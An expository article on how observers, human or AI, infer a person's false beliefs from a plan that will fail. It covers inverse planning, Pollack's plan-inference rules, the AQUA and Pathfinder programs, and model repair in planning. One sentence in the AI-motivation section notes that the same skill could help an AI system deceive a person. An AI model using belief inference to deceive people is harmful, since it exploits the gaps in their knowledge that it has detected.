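# Inferring a Person's False Beliefs from the Plan They Propose

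## What a flawed plan reveals about the person who proposes it

Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science both study how to infer false beliefs from plans. One agent, the proposer, proposes a plan. Another, the observer, which may be a person or an AI system, expects the plan to fail and tries to work out what the proposer must believe for it to have looked sensible. The relevant research comes from automated planning, the study of conversation, psychology and, more recently, AI safety.

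Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, illustrate the problem with a hospital example. A doctor, Alice, prescribes penicillin for an ear infection to Charlie, a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it. Her intern, Bob, knows about the allergy. If Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs about the world are correct, he must conclude that either she wishes to harm Charlie or Charlie is no longer allergic. The more practical reading is that Alice does not know about the allergy, which gives Bob a reason to ask her whether she took it into account.

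Bob has to infer what Alice knows from the prescription, his own knowledge of the patient, and a general expectation that doctors want their patients to get well. His confidence should depend on how probable each explanation of her choice was before he saw the prescription, but even without numbers he can see that one gap in her knowledge would make her decision reasonable.

### Plans, world models and inverse planning

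Planning researchers have exact terms for what has gone wrong here. A goal is a set of facts that the planner wants to be true at the end. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach the goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard formal version, in which a planning problem is a model M = (D, I, G). D holds the facts that can vary and the available actions, I is the initial state, or the set of facts true at the start, and G is the goal. A plan is valid by M if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains G.

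A plan can fail because a step's preconditions don't hold when its turn comes, or because every step is carried out but the goal still isn't achieved. Whether a plan is valid therefore depends on the model used to judge it. An agent's world model is its version of D and I, meaning its beliefs about what actions require and bring about, and about the current facts. In Alice's world model, Charlie has no allergy and penicillin cures him. In Bob's, penicillin causes a severe reaction, so the prescription is valid only in Alice's model. A false belief is a part of the proposer's world model that does not match the world, though in practice Bob can only compare Alice's model with his own.

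Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others, and to predict their behaviour from them, theory of mind. In the classic false-belief task, the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look for it in the basket can attribute to her a belief that the child knows to be false.

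The child in that test knows what Sally believes, having watched her miss the move, and has to predict what she will do. Bob has to reason in the opposite direction, from what Alice has done to what she believes. This is called inverse planning, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave it an influential formal treatment in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They start from a principle of rationality, the expectation that people plan more or less rationally to achieve their goals given their beliefs, and work backward from an action to the goals and beliefs that would have led a rational planner to take it. They compare this to vision, where the brain infers a scene from an image, and call both problems ill-posed. Many combinations of belief and goal produce the same action, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge of what people tend to think and want.

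"More or less rationally" usually has a precise meaning in this literature. A softmax-rational agent (also called Boltzmann-rational) chooses better options more often than worse ones, with

P(a) ∝ exp(α · EU(a)),

where EU(a) is the value the agent expects from action a. In the version that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use, α = 0 gives random choice, and the larger α becomes, the closer the agent comes to always picking the best option. The expectation is the agent's own, so someone with a badly mistaken world model can be softmax-rational and fail every time.

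Baker and colleagues described how beliefs would enter the inference, but they left beliefs out of the models they tested. They assumed that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs match the facts. An observer built this way cannot infer a false belief, just as Bob could not when he assumed that Alice was right about everything. Other researchers have since included beliefs in their models. *AutoToM* (2025), which presents a system that builds such observer models automatically, defines the framework as a way to infer unobservable mental states, such as beliefs and goals.

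### Five explanations of the same plan

Alice's prescription has at least five possible explanations. Critch and Krueger mention three, but the other two matter just as much to an observer who has to respond to the plan.

- Alice may have a false belief about a fact. She thinks that Charlie tolerates penicillin.
- She may have a false belief about how an action works. She knows about the allergy, but thinks that a low dose cannot set off a reaction.
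- She may have a goal that Bob does not expect. Harming Charlie is the sinister version. A supervised test of whether the allergy persists would be a more ordinary one.
- She may have slipped in planning. She knows about the allergy and knows what penicillin does to allergic patients, and she wrote the usual prescription for an ear infection without connecting the two.
- Bob may be the one in error. Charlie may have outgrown the allergy, or Bob may have confused him with another patient.

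The difference between a mistaken fact and a mistaken idea of an action lies mostly in how far the damage spreads. If Alice lacks one fact about Charlie, the mistake ends with Charlie. If she is wrong about low doses, she will make it again with the next allergic patient. Chakraborti and colleagues give a mechanical example of a mistaken idea of an action. The Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and this is not obvious to the person operating it. To that person, "pick up the block, move, put down the block" looks like a complete plan, and following it can topple the robot. The operator may be right about where the robot, the block and the destination are. The mistakes are about the actions: in the operator's model "move" requires neither a tucked arm nor a lowered torso, and "tuck" does not lower the torso, as it does on the real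 robot. (The paper is about how a robot can justify its own plans to people, but the same mismatch appears when the person does the planning.)

Slips can produce equally bad plans without any false belief. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent that shares the observer's model of its environment but still fails. The agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead, acts, and then looks ahead again. In a maze with locked doors and single-use keys, it may therefore spend a key on one door and end up stuck in front of the next. The agent can also confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks aims for "paer", or carry out an action it did not intend. Alice would make this last mistake if she had another drug in mind but wrote "penicillin".

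People who watch others seem to take this ambiguity for granted. Evans and colleagues showed 40 people the path of a man who takes a long way round to a vegetarian café when a noodle shop on the map is closed, and asked them to explain it in writing. Some wrote that he had set out for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Others cited his preferences, or suggested that he was avoiding the temptation of a donut shop on the shorter route, which was rated lower than the other two explanations. The participants knew nothing about the man's habits and could not tell from the path alone which explanation was right. This is a lack of identifiability, meaning that the available evidence could not, even in principle, single out one explanation.

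### How a proposal differs from watched behaviour

Most of this research concerns observers who watch someone act. A plan stated in advance is a different kind of evidence, and in some respects a better one.

A stated plan presents all the intended steps at once, so an observer can see what is missing. Someone who watches a neighbour leave the house without her keys can't yet tell whether she has forgotten them, because she may turn round. Alanqary and colleagues use a similar case to show how much the inference depends on when she turns back. If she does so after one step, an observer might think she walked out by accident, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, a badly made plan seems likelier. If she had described her morning beforehand, the observer could have noticed the missing step while the keys were still within reach. However, people leave out steps they consider obvious, which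 weakens this evidence. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) notes that "Let's carry this box into the lounge" is a far more efficient message than a series of low-level motor instructions. An operator who tells a colleague to "move the Fetch to the other table" may know that the robot's arm has to be tucked in first. A missing step is evidence of a false belief only if the proposer would have mentioned that step had they known about it.

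A person also states a plan before seeing anything that would correct it. The man on his way to the café may have changed course when he saw that the noodle shop was closed. His path would then combine his original plan with a correction, and an observer would have to separate the two. If he had said he was going out for noodles, he would have clearly revealed his mistaken belief that the shop was open. But an observer who hears only the plan misses whatever the correction would have shown.

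Some recent work relies on that kind of improvement over time. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people value from what they do, and normally assume that people act almost optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this a big limitation when the person is still learning, and study an observer who watches someone start out badly and get better. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring that person's preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their assumptions describe how the learner behaves over many rounds, but a plan that someone proposes once gives the observer a single round, before any learning has taken place.

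The observer can make up for this by asking. Dafoe and colleagues point out that agents can often learn more about each other by sharing information explicitly than by observation. When Bob asks about the allergy, Alice's answer helps him tell why she proposed the plan. "What allergy?" points to a missing fact, and "the dose is too low to matter" to a false belief about the drug. If Alice says "oh no, of course", she has slipped, and if she says that Charlie tested negative last year, the mistake is Bob's. Malice is the one explanation that Bob can't easily test this way, because Alice could give any of these answers if she meant harm. Dafoe and colleagues note more generally that a listener cannot trust what the informed party says unless the two have enough common interest. This is a minor worry for most joint planning, because the proposer wants the plan to work.

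### Why AI systems need to make this inference

Critch and Krueger's main argument for studying belief inference is that preference learning depends on it. Preference learning aims to have AI systems work out what people want, often from their behaviour, and act accordingly. They argue that if a system's model of people doesn't allow for false beliefs, the system will infer that anyone who fails because of one wanted to fail.

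Their notation shows why. They describe inferring preferences as solving B(p) = b, where b is the behaviour, p the person's preferences, and B the mapping from preferences to behaviour. The person's beliefs help determine B. Writing those beliefs separately as w gives B(p, w) = b, which has two unknowns. A system that assumes the person shares its world model fixes w in advance. It can then adjust only p, so it has to explain any mismatch between the behaviour and the facts as a strange preference.

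The maze experiment by Alanqary and colleagues shows something close to this. In one animation, the agent is trying to reach a red gem but uses up a key on the first of two doors, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. The human observers (18 after exclusions) recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could tell that the agent would never get it. At the same moment, a softmax-rational observer model, which assumes that the agent has planned over the entire maze and makes only random missteps, lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. The agent's mistake was a planning slip, so the result supports Critch and Krueger by analogy. It also suggests that "wanting to fail" overstates what a system would conclude, since the model inferred a different goal at which the agent could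 still succeed. That error may well be more troublesome, because the conclusion doesn't look odd.

In the model of Evans and colleagues, if the man in the noodle-shop example was wrongly confident that the shop was open, his path is best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If he did not think it was open, his path gives no information about whether he likes them. A recommendation system that assumed he knew the opening hours would therefore learn nothing about his taste for noodles, even though he had gone out of his way to get them.

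Much earlier, in research on conversation, Pollack's 1986 paper *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* criticized the same assumption. Existing systems for inferring a speaker's plan assumed that the speaker and the system had identical beliefs about actions. Such a system often cannot make sense of a question that arises from an invalid plan, so it has no principled way to produce a useful answer. For example, someone who asks the operator how to drive the Fetch with its arm stretched out needs to be told that the arm is a problem, and a system can only raise this if it can represent that the person doesn't know it.

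Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that agents need in order to cooperate, the first of which is understanding other agents, including their beliefs. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to judge whether a fast-walking pedestrian looking at a phone is aware of the car. A car that assumed he knew as much about the road as it did would expect him to stop at the kerb. Critch and Krueger add that the same skill is relevant to when a system should defer to a person, and that it could help a system deceive one.

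## Explaining a plan by the belief that would justify it

Pollack wanted a system that could tell people what was wrong with their plans, and she began with what it means to have a plan. Most planning researchers had treated a plan as a structured set of actions that leads to some result if carried out in the right circumstances. She argued that an observer does better to treat it as a state of mind, because the person who has the plan may be wrong about what his actions will do. In her example, she plans to find out how Kathy is feeling by phoning the hospital and asking for Kathy's room. If Kathy has already gone home, the call won't reach her, but Pollack still has a plan.

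The systems that Pollack criticised for assuming shared beliefs had no good way to describe such a case. One of the earliest and most influential, by James Allen, contained a rule that said roughly that if a person wants some fact to be true, he may want to perform an action that has this fact as a precondition. Someone who wants a door unlocked, for example, probably wants to go through it. Pollack pointed out that the rule doesn't specify who has to believe in the precondition. If the observer does, the proposer may not share that belief and may be planning something else. If the rule refers to the proposer's belief, the observer needs some way to find out about it. Allen's system avoided the problem by using one set of action descriptions for both parties. Carberry made much the same complaint in *User Models* (1986).

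### Having a plan that cannot work

Pollack's definition of having a plan has six conditions, three about belief and three about intention. A proposer has a plan to bring about some result by performing a set of acts if he believes that

- he can carry out each of the acts,
- carrying them all out will bring about the result, and
- each act plays a part in the plan,

and if he also intends to carry out each act, to do so as a way of bringing about the result, and to have each act play its part. All six conditions concern the proposer's mind, so he can meet them however badly he has misjudged the world. His plan is invalid if at least one of the beliefs is false, in which case he cannot realise at least one of the intentions. In practice, an observer judges a plan invalid when she attributes to the proposer a belief that she does not share. (Pollack makes the proposer "he" and the observer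 "she", which helps to keep them apart.)

The 1986 paper covers only what Pollack calls simple plans, in which performing one act automatically amounts to performing the next. Typing `DEL .` in her mail program deletes the current message, and deleting it may in turn clean out the mail file. Typing `HEADER 15`, by contrast, only makes message 15 the current one, and the user still has to type `DEL .` to delete it. Simple plans exclude such preparatory steps, and therefore much ordinary planning. The operator's plan for the Fetch robot would not qualify, because picking up the block prepares for the move and the move prepares for putting it down.

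### Tom and the mail file

Most of Pollack's argument rests on one example. A user of a computer mail system tells the observer that he wants to "prevent Tom from reading my mail file", and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. The observer infers a plan with a single act, in which restricting the file is itself what keeps Tom out. By Pollack's definition, she thereby attributes three beliefs to the user:

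- EXEC(restrict the file): he can restrict the file to faculty readers.
- EXEC(exclude Tom): he can keep Tom from reading it.
- GEN(restrict the file, exclude Tom): by restricting the file, he will keep Tom from reading it.

EXEC is short for "executable" and GEN for "generates", Pollack's word for the relation between an act and whatever one automatically does by performing it. The observer can now compare each of these beliefs with her own.

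If the observer thinks the mail system has no faculty-only setting, the plan contains an unexecutable act. Pollack's sample reply points this out and suggests moving the file into a password-protected subdirectory. If she thinks nothing would keep Tom out, she should say that too, but she has no alternative to offer.

In an ill-formed plan, the user may be able to perform every act, but the acts do not fit together as he expects. Suppose Tom manages the computer system. The observer can answer the user's question by giving him the command for restricting the file, but she should add that Tom will still be able to read his mail, because file permissions don't apply to the system manager.

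A plan can have both faults. Pollack counts eight combinations, depending on whether the act is executable, whether the goal is, and whether the plan is well formed. She rules out only the one in which the act is executable and the plan is well formed but the goal is not executable. If the user can restrict the file, and restricting it keeps Tom out, then he can keep Tom out. In her account, what the observer should say depends on relevance and salience as well as the type of fault.

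### When the observer cannot see the reason

Awkwardly, the definition seems to cover even plans that baffle the listener. Suppose someone says he wants to talk to Kathy, so he needs to find out how to stand on his head. Pollack notes that in many contexts "Huh?" is a perfectly reasonable reply. But the speaker seems to meet all six conditions. He thinks he can learn to stand on his head and that this will lead to a conversation with Kathy, and he intends to do it for that reason. By the definition, he has an ill-formed plan, just like someone who asks for the hospital's phone number after Kathy has gone home.

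The observer can tell the caller that his plan will fail because Kathy is no longer at the hospital. She can't give the other speaker a similar explanation, because she has no idea why he thinks standing on his head would help. Pollack calls the second speaker's query incoherent.

A plan can also be incoherent in a less silly way. In the mail example, suppose instead that Tom is on the faculty and the observer believes the user knows this. The user is now proposing to keep Tom out by giving access to a group that includes him. The user's words are the same as before, and the observer can attribute the same plan to him, but she no longer understands it.

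To capture the difference, Pollack required the observer to explain the belief that connects the act to the goal. "Restricting this file will keep Tom out" is a belief about two particular acts. It should follow from a more general belief about acts of those kinds, together with a belief about the circumstances. She wrote the general belief as

CGEN(a, b, C),

meaning that acts of type a generate acts of type b whenever condition C holds (the extra letter stands for "conditionally"). In the hospital example, a is calling a place, b is getting through to a person, and C is that the person is there. If the caller believes this rule and also believes that Kathy is in the hospital, his plan makes sense. The observer agrees with him about the rule, so she knows that his mistake is about where Kathy is. To explain the plan of the man who wants to stand on his head, she would need to attribute to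 him some rule that connects headstands with conversation, and she has no grounds for doing so.

A plan is ill-formed if the observer can find such an explanation for it, and incoherent if she can't. Incoherence therefore depends on her knowledge as much as on the proposer's. Pollack remarks that the question about headstands might make perfect sense if Kathy were hanging by her feet in gravity boots.

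Planning slips are harder to explain this way. Suppose Alice's prescription was a slip, and Bob, her intern, is certain she knew of the danger. He then can't explain the prescription by attributing a false belief to her. By Pollack's criterion the prescription is incoherent, although anyone who has worked in a hospital would suspect that Alice had not been thinking.

### Two rules for finding the belief

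Pollack's observer looks for explanations in her own knowledge. In the mail example, she knows that restricting a file to a group keeps a person out if two conditions hold:

CGEN(restrict the file to a group, exclude a person, C1 and C2),

where C1 is that the person is not in the group, and C2 is that the person is not the system manager.

The simplest assumption is that the user knows this rule too. In general, if an observer believes CGEN(a, b, C) and thinks that the proposer intends to do a, the observer may infer that the proposer believes the same rule, believes that C holds, and intends to do a in order to do b. The user in the example would then believe that Tom is neither on the faculty nor the system manager. If Tom is the system manager, the user is wrong only about Tom, and the observer should tell the user that the restriction won't work because "he's the system manager".

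The observer can also attribute to the user a version of her own rule with one condition missing. If her rule is CGEN(a, b, C1 and C2), she attributes to him CGEN(a, b, C1) and the belief that C1 holds. The user may then know that Tom is the manager, but he does not know that managers can override file permissions, so the observer should tell him this.

The right reply depends on what the user already knows. A user who knows Tom's job, but not what it allows him to do, may respond to "he's the system manager" with "I know, so what?" A user who doesn't know Tom's job may wonder why the observer brought up system managers. In terms of the five explanations of Alice's prescription, being wrong about Tom's job is a false belief about a fact, while having a rule that lacks a condition is a false belief about how an action works.

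The observer's choice of explanation depends on what she already thinks the user knows. She attributes a belief to him only by default, as long as she has no reason to think he believes the opposite. If they both know that Tom is the manager, she can't suppose that the user thinks otherwise, so only the explanation with the missing condition remains. If she has no idea what he knows about Tom, both explanations are open to her, and the paper gives no way to rank them. She could then use Pollack's example reply to a user who has made both mistakes, which mentions Tom's job and what it allows him to do. It is a clause longer than it needs to be, but it covers whichever fact the user is missing.

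The rule about missing conditions is also looser than the example suggests, because it doesn't specify which condition the proposer has missed. The observer could instead drop C1 and suppose that the user thinks a faculty-only setting keeps out everyone except the manager, including the faculty. This would explain why someone who knows that Tom is on the faculty still wants to use the setting, and it would turn Pollack's incoherent query into an ill-formed one. A sensible observer would reject this explanation, since a person who asks for a faculty-only setting presumably knows that it lets faculty in. But she would be relying on her sense of what people are likely to know, which is not part of the rule, and she would have to judge one such explanation for each condition in the rule.

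Pollack presented the missing condition as only one variation that an observer might consider, and she allowed for further rules, including some for typical misconceptions. She implemented the model in a program called SPIRIT, short for "System for Plan Inference that Reasons about Invalidities Too", and described both at greater length in her dissertation, *Inferring Domain Plans in Question-Answering* (1986). SPIRIT answered only a few key examples of questions about computer mail. These examples show that a computer can carry out the reasoning, but they are too few to indicate how often the program would find the belief that a real user holds.

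### Looking for a familiar kind of mistake

Two years later, Quilici, Dyer and Flowers, in *Recognizing and Responding to Plan-Oriented Misconceptions* (1988), proposed a more direct way to find the source of a mistake. They studied conversations in which novices ask an experienced adviser for help with the Unix operating system. The adviser, who is the observer here, starts with a list of typical explanations for mistaken beliefs about plans.

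In their main example, a novice tries to remove a file with the `rm` command and gets the message "permission denied", even though he owns the file. The adviser explains that he needs write permission for the directory that contains the file, and does not need to own the file itself. He asks how to get write permission, tries the command she gives him, and gets the same message. She tells him that he has to own the directory to make it writeable, so he concludes that he has to own the directory to remove the file.

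This is wrong, though it is easy to see how he arrived at it. The adviser deals with it in four steps:

1. She checks whether she shares his belief, and finds that she does not.
2. She confirms that it is a misconception by explaining why she doesn't share it. She believes that owning the directory is not a precondition for removing a file, and that write permission on the directory is.
3. She looks for an explanation of why he holds the belief, going through the typical explanations for mistakes about preconditions until she finds one that fits what she knows. Here the novice has taken a precondition for one of the preconditions and treated it as a precondition for the goal itself. He needs to own the directory in order to get write permission, and he needs write permission in order to remove the file.
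4. She gives him both explanations.

The novice therefore learns that ownership matters only if he does not already have write permission. He still can't remove the file himself, so the adviser suggests that he contact someone who can. According to Quilici and colleagues, earlier work by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel had focused mostly on correcting such mistakes and offering alternatives. For example, a student who asks too late in the term how to drop a course learns that he can take an incomplete instead. Such a correction gets him past the immediate problem but may leave him with the belief that caused it.

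Quilici and colleagues list ten typical explanations, grouped by whether the proposer is wrong about which plan suits a goal, what a plan requires, or what an action causes.

| The proposer is wrong about | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan suits a goal | The plan serves a different goal | He uses `ls` to display the contents of a file, but it lists file names |
| Which plan suits a goal | The plan lacks an effect he needs | He uses `ls` to list all his files, but it leaves out names that begin with a period |
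| Which plan suits a goal | He has no way to meet one of the plan's preconditions | He tries to read another user's mail file, which only she can open |
| Which plan suits a goal | The plan interferes with another of his goals | He combines two commands where one would save time |
| What a plan requires | The precondition belongs to an intermediate step | He thinks that he must own a directory to remove a file from it |
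| What a plan requires | The precondition applies to only one of several plans | He thinks that all editing needs a smart terminal, but only one editor does |
| What a plan requires | The precondition is too specific | He thinks that he must delete a file to create one, but he only needs free space |
| What an action causes | The action has a different effect | He thinks that typing `remove` deleted a file, but it clears out old mail |
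| What an action causes | The effect depends on a condition that does not hold | He fears that he has deleted the system's command files, which only an administrator can do |
| What an action causes | He has misread another effect | His mail seems to have gone, but it has only moved to another file |

Each of these explanations is a pattern of relations between actions, conditions and results that is not specific to Unix, so an adviser can use it for a mistake nobody has recorded before. Many tutoring systems of the time relied on a database that paired each known error with an explanation, and they could not handle an error missing from it.

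The second step of the procedure can lead an adviser who knows less than the proposer to correct him when he is right. No adviser has a complete list of what isn't a precondition, so Quilici and colleagues use the rule of thumb that anything not among an action's known preconditions isn't one. Suppose an adviser knows that the Fetch has to tuck in its arm before it drives, but not that it has to lower its torso. When an operator tells her that the torso must come down first, she assumes that this is not a precondition because it isn't among those she knows. Since she does know of another precondition, the tucked arm, she wrongly concludes that she has confirmed a misconception. Quilici and colleagues allow that an adviser who cannot confirm a misconception might adopt the proposer's belief herself, but under this rule she will rarely fail to confirm one.

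Quilici and colleagues implemented the procedure in a program called AQUA and used it on at least two mistaken beliefs for each of the explanations in the table. They report that its replies were similar to those of the human advisers they had observed, and sometimes more informative, but the comparison was informal. AQUA also received the novice's beliefs as input, so it didn't have to infer them, which is the hardest part of the problem. In the example, the novice never says at the outset that he thinks he must own a file to remove it. He mentions that he checked and does own it, and the adviser has to work out why he checked. She can't compare his words with a list of every false belief he could hold about `rm`, because the number is potentially infinite, as Quilici and colleagues acknowledge.

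SPIRIT and AQUA are therefore useful at different stages. An observer can use Pollack's rules to infer a belief that would justify a plan. If the belief is already stated, she can use the four-step procedure to find what misled the proposer into holding it. Quilici and colleagues complain that SPIRIT doesn't specify how the cause of a mistake should affect the reply. That seems too harsh, since Pollack's replies about Tom differ because the causes of the mistakes differ.

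### Ranking the explanations

AQUA went through its potential explanations one at a time and stopped at the first that fit. This works well only if no other explanation would also fit. Randall Calistri, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued that others often would fit. Even correct plans are frequently ambiguous to an observer, and a flawed plan has many more possible explanations.

Calistri (1990), in *Classifying and Detecting Plan-Based Misconceptions for Robust Plans*, identified sixteen ways in which someone can put a plan together wrongly, each with its own type of misconception. He then reduced them to ten that an outside observer can detect and tell apart (not the ten explanations in the table). In doing so, he acknowledged early on that an observer can't always tell which misconception produced a plan. The exact numbers matter less, because he had counted fifteen types and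 kept five in an earlier report, *Classifying and Detecting Plan-Based Misconceptions* (1989), and he claimed only that the later classification was complete for plans that fit his representation.

Calistri also divided the ten types into constraint misconceptions and structural ones, according to how hard they are to recognise. His observer has a plan hierarchy, which stores goals and the steps that achieve them, and looks for a path through it that explains what the person has said. A constraint misconception is a mistake about which objects to use, what has to be true beforehand, or the order of the steps. The plan is still in the hierarchy, and the observer only has to explain why it breaks a condition. Walking to a noodle shop that is closed would presumably be an example. With a structural misconception, the person is wrong about how the steps make up a plan, so the plan is not in the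 hierarchy and the observer has to alter the hierarchy to find it. Calistri found that the work of recognising a constraint misconception grows no faster with the size of the problem than it does for a correct plan, whereas structural misconceptions lead to a combinatorial explosion.

To keep this under control, his program Pathfinder used A*, a search algorithm that always continues with the most promising partial solution. Pathfinder's partial solutions were unfinished explanations of what the person had said, ranked by probability, which the program updated whenever it added a step or a misconception. Calistri thought the probabilities of ordinary steps were fairly easy to estimate, but how likely someone is to have a particular misconception is much less obvious. He therefore broke each misconception down into features that the program could assess separately using a user model, a record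 of information about the person. One of these features was similarity, because people are more likely to confuse things that are alike, as when a novice types `remove` to delete a file.

Calistri tested all this on real conversations, many more than anyone had collected before as far as he knew. He published them with a classification of each in *An Annotated Compendium of Naturally Occurring Plan-Based Misconceptions* (1989). Their sources included a Usenet newsgroup, a radio talk show and online computer dialogues, and they covered subjects such as income tax, investments and the text editor Emacs. He could classify 94 of 97 examples. He then ran Pathfinder on 58 cases, 39 taken directly from the transcripts and 19 variations on them. He found its interpretations completely reasonable in 53 cases. In four others, the program ranked the correct explanation highest but gave the alternatives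 unreasonable probabilities, and in one it was wrong.

These results are much stronger evidence than the demonstrations of SPIRIT and AQUA, but a reasonable interpretation may still be wrong, as with the man on his way to the café. Some of the conversations also fitted more than one class of misconception. Pathfinder could then save time by choosing the class that was easier to search for, but that ease is not evidence that the person held that kind of misconception.

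Pollack also addressed the problem of competing explanations. In *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, Konolige and Pollack (1989) treat attributing beliefs and intentions as a form of argument, in which the observer can state why she prefers one explanation to another and can withdraw a conclusion if a better argument turns up. In *Weighted Abduction for Plan Ascription*, Appelt and Pollack (1992) translate that model into a form of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. They give the inferences numerical weights so that the observer can compare the results.

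### What someone has to write down first

An observer who finds an explanation of this kind can tell the proposer exactly which fact or condition he has missed. She can do this only because somebody has already described the relevant part of the world for her, including what each command does, what it requires, and what can override it. Pollack thought it would be straightforward to expand SPIRIT's knowledge. Quilici and colleagues assumed that the adviser had the knowledge she needed, and left the question of how she might acquire it to later research.

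Hand-written knowledge is laborious to produce, and an observer who relies on it cannot notice that a condition is missing from someone else's rule if it is also missing from hers. If whoever wrote the rules for the mail system had forgotten that managers can override permissions, the observer would have judged the user's plan valid and given him the command. Planning researchers later replaced some of the hand-written rules about likely mistakes with an automatic search for changes to a world model, but that search also needs a model to start from.

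Pollack acknowledges in a footnote that the observer in her model always takes its own beliefs to be complete and correct. She defends this assumption as reasonable for a system that answers questions, and it probably is for a mail program that explains its own commands. She adds that more general conversational systems would have to give up the assumption and would sometimes have to revise their own beliefs when they disagree with the user. Bob is already in that position, so he has reason to look at Charlie's records again before he decides what Alice must have overlooked.

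## Finding the smallest change to the world model that makes the plan work

An observer who follows Pollack's rules makes small changes to her own knowledge, such as dropping a condition from a rule, until the proposer's plan makes sense. Planning researchers have since written programs that search for such changes. The observer has a model M = (D, I, G), and the proposed plan is not valid in M. She wants the smallest set of changes to D and I that produces a model M′ in which the plan is valid. Each change adds or removes one fact in the initial state I, or one precondition or effect of an action in D. She leaves the goal G alone because she assumes she knows what the proposer wants. M′ is her guess at the proposer's world model, and the changes are the false beliefs she suspects.

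The observer has to look for the smallest set of changes because large ones are too easy to find. Lin, Grastien and Bercher point out in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (2023) that any plan becomes valid if its actions have no preconditions and the last one achieves the whole goal. A proposer with those beliefs would think that any plan works.

### A pump, a truck and a closed bridge

Suppose that Ruth, who runs a relief depot, wants to get a water pump to a clinic across the river. She proposes to load the pump onto a truck, drive the truck over the bridge to the clinic, and unload the pump. Her colleague Omar knows that the county has closed the bridge to trucks. In his model, driving a truck over a bridge requires that the truck is on the near side and that the bridge is open to trucks. The plan therefore fails at the crossing, and exactly three single changes would repair it:

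- Add "the bridge is open to trucks" to the initial facts. Ruth thinks that the bridge is open, perhaps because it was open last week.
- Remove "the bridge is open to trucks" from the preconditions of driving over it. Ruth does not know about the restriction on trucks, and thinks that a truck can cross wherever a car can.
- Add "the bridge is open to trucks" to the effects of loading the pump. Ruth thinks that loading the pump opens the bridge.

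Each repair makes one change, so counting changes gives Omar no reason to reject the repair in which loading a pump opens a bridge, even though nobody would believe that. After he rejects it on other grounds, he still has a tie between a false belief about a fact and a false belief about how an action works. These call for different replies, as in the case of Tom and the mail file.

Now suppose that trucks also need a permit to cross, even when the bridge is open, and that Ruth's plan has no step for getting one. The crossing has two unmet preconditions, and no single change satisfies both. There are three possible repairs for the missing permit. Ruth may think that the truck already has a permit, she may not know that it needs one, or she may think that loading the truck produces one, which is plausible if the depot hands out paperwork at the loading bay. Omar can combine any of these with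 any of the three repairs for the bridge, so he now has nine explanations tied at two changes each.

The permit example also shows that the number of changes is a poor measure of how much someone has got wrong. If Ruth doesn't know that the bridge has special rules for trucks, she has one gap in her knowledge, but Omar counts two changes, as many as for two unrelated mistakes. Or she may know about the permit and not have mentioned it because every driver at the depot gets one. Omar can allow for this by trying to add steps to the plan before he changes the model. If he adds "get a permit" before the crossing, he doesn't need to attribute a false belief about permits to her. If he knows of no step that would open the bridge, he still has to explain why she wants to use it.

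### Why this plan and not another

A model in which Ruth's plan is valid explains why she expects it to succeed, but not why she chose it. Suppose Omar knows of a newer bridge downstream that is open to trucks and on a shorter route. Even if Ruth thinks the old bridge is open, that gives her no reason to take the longer route. To explain her choice, Omar also has to suppose that she doesn't know about the new bridge or thinks trucks can't use it. He needs a model in which her plan is optimal, meaning that no other valid plan is shorter.

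Looking only for changes that make a plan valid can also miss a false belief entirely. Suppose the old bridge is the only one and is open to trucks, but Ruth proposes a three-hour detour through the hills. Her plan is already valid in Omar's model, so the smallest set of changes that makes it valid is empty. If he instead asks what would make the detour optimal, he can infer that Ruth probably thinks the bridge is closed.

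*A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) treats optimality as a stricter form of validity, since the changes must make the plan work and also rule out any better plan. Model reconciliation, in which a system justifies its own plan by correcting a person's model, usually requires optimality. The survey also mentions a method for generating "lies", which are changes that make an observed plan look optimal whether or not they match the model that produced it. Omar is looking for the same kind of change, because the beliefs that explain Ruth's choice don't have to be true. But he has to assume that she looked for the best plan. If she never thought about other routes, requiring optimality will lead him to attribute false beliefs about them to her.

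### Programs that repair planning models

Lin, Grastien and Bercher wrote their program for people who make mistakes when they describe a planning problem to a computer. The modeller supplies a plan that works in reality but that the model rules out, and the program proposes the fewest changes to the model that would allow it. None of these programs was designed to infer beliefs, but Omar could apply this one to Ruth's plan by entering his own model as the flawed one and her plan as the one that should work. The proposed changes would be a guess at what she believes. But if she has read this morning's notice about the bridge and he hasn't, the same changes would correct his model, and the calculation can't distinguish the two cases.

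The program builds up lists of changes, each of which contains at least one change that it cannot avoid:

1. It runs through the plan until it reaches a step with an unmet precondition.
2. It lists the changes that could fix this. It can remove the precondition, add the missing fact to the effects of an earlier step, or, if an earlier step made the fact false, remove that effect.
3. It finds the smallest set of changes that includes at least one from every list so far, applies that set to the original model, and runs through the plan again.

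It stops when the plan works. Every possible repair has to include something from each list, so no smaller set could have succeeded.

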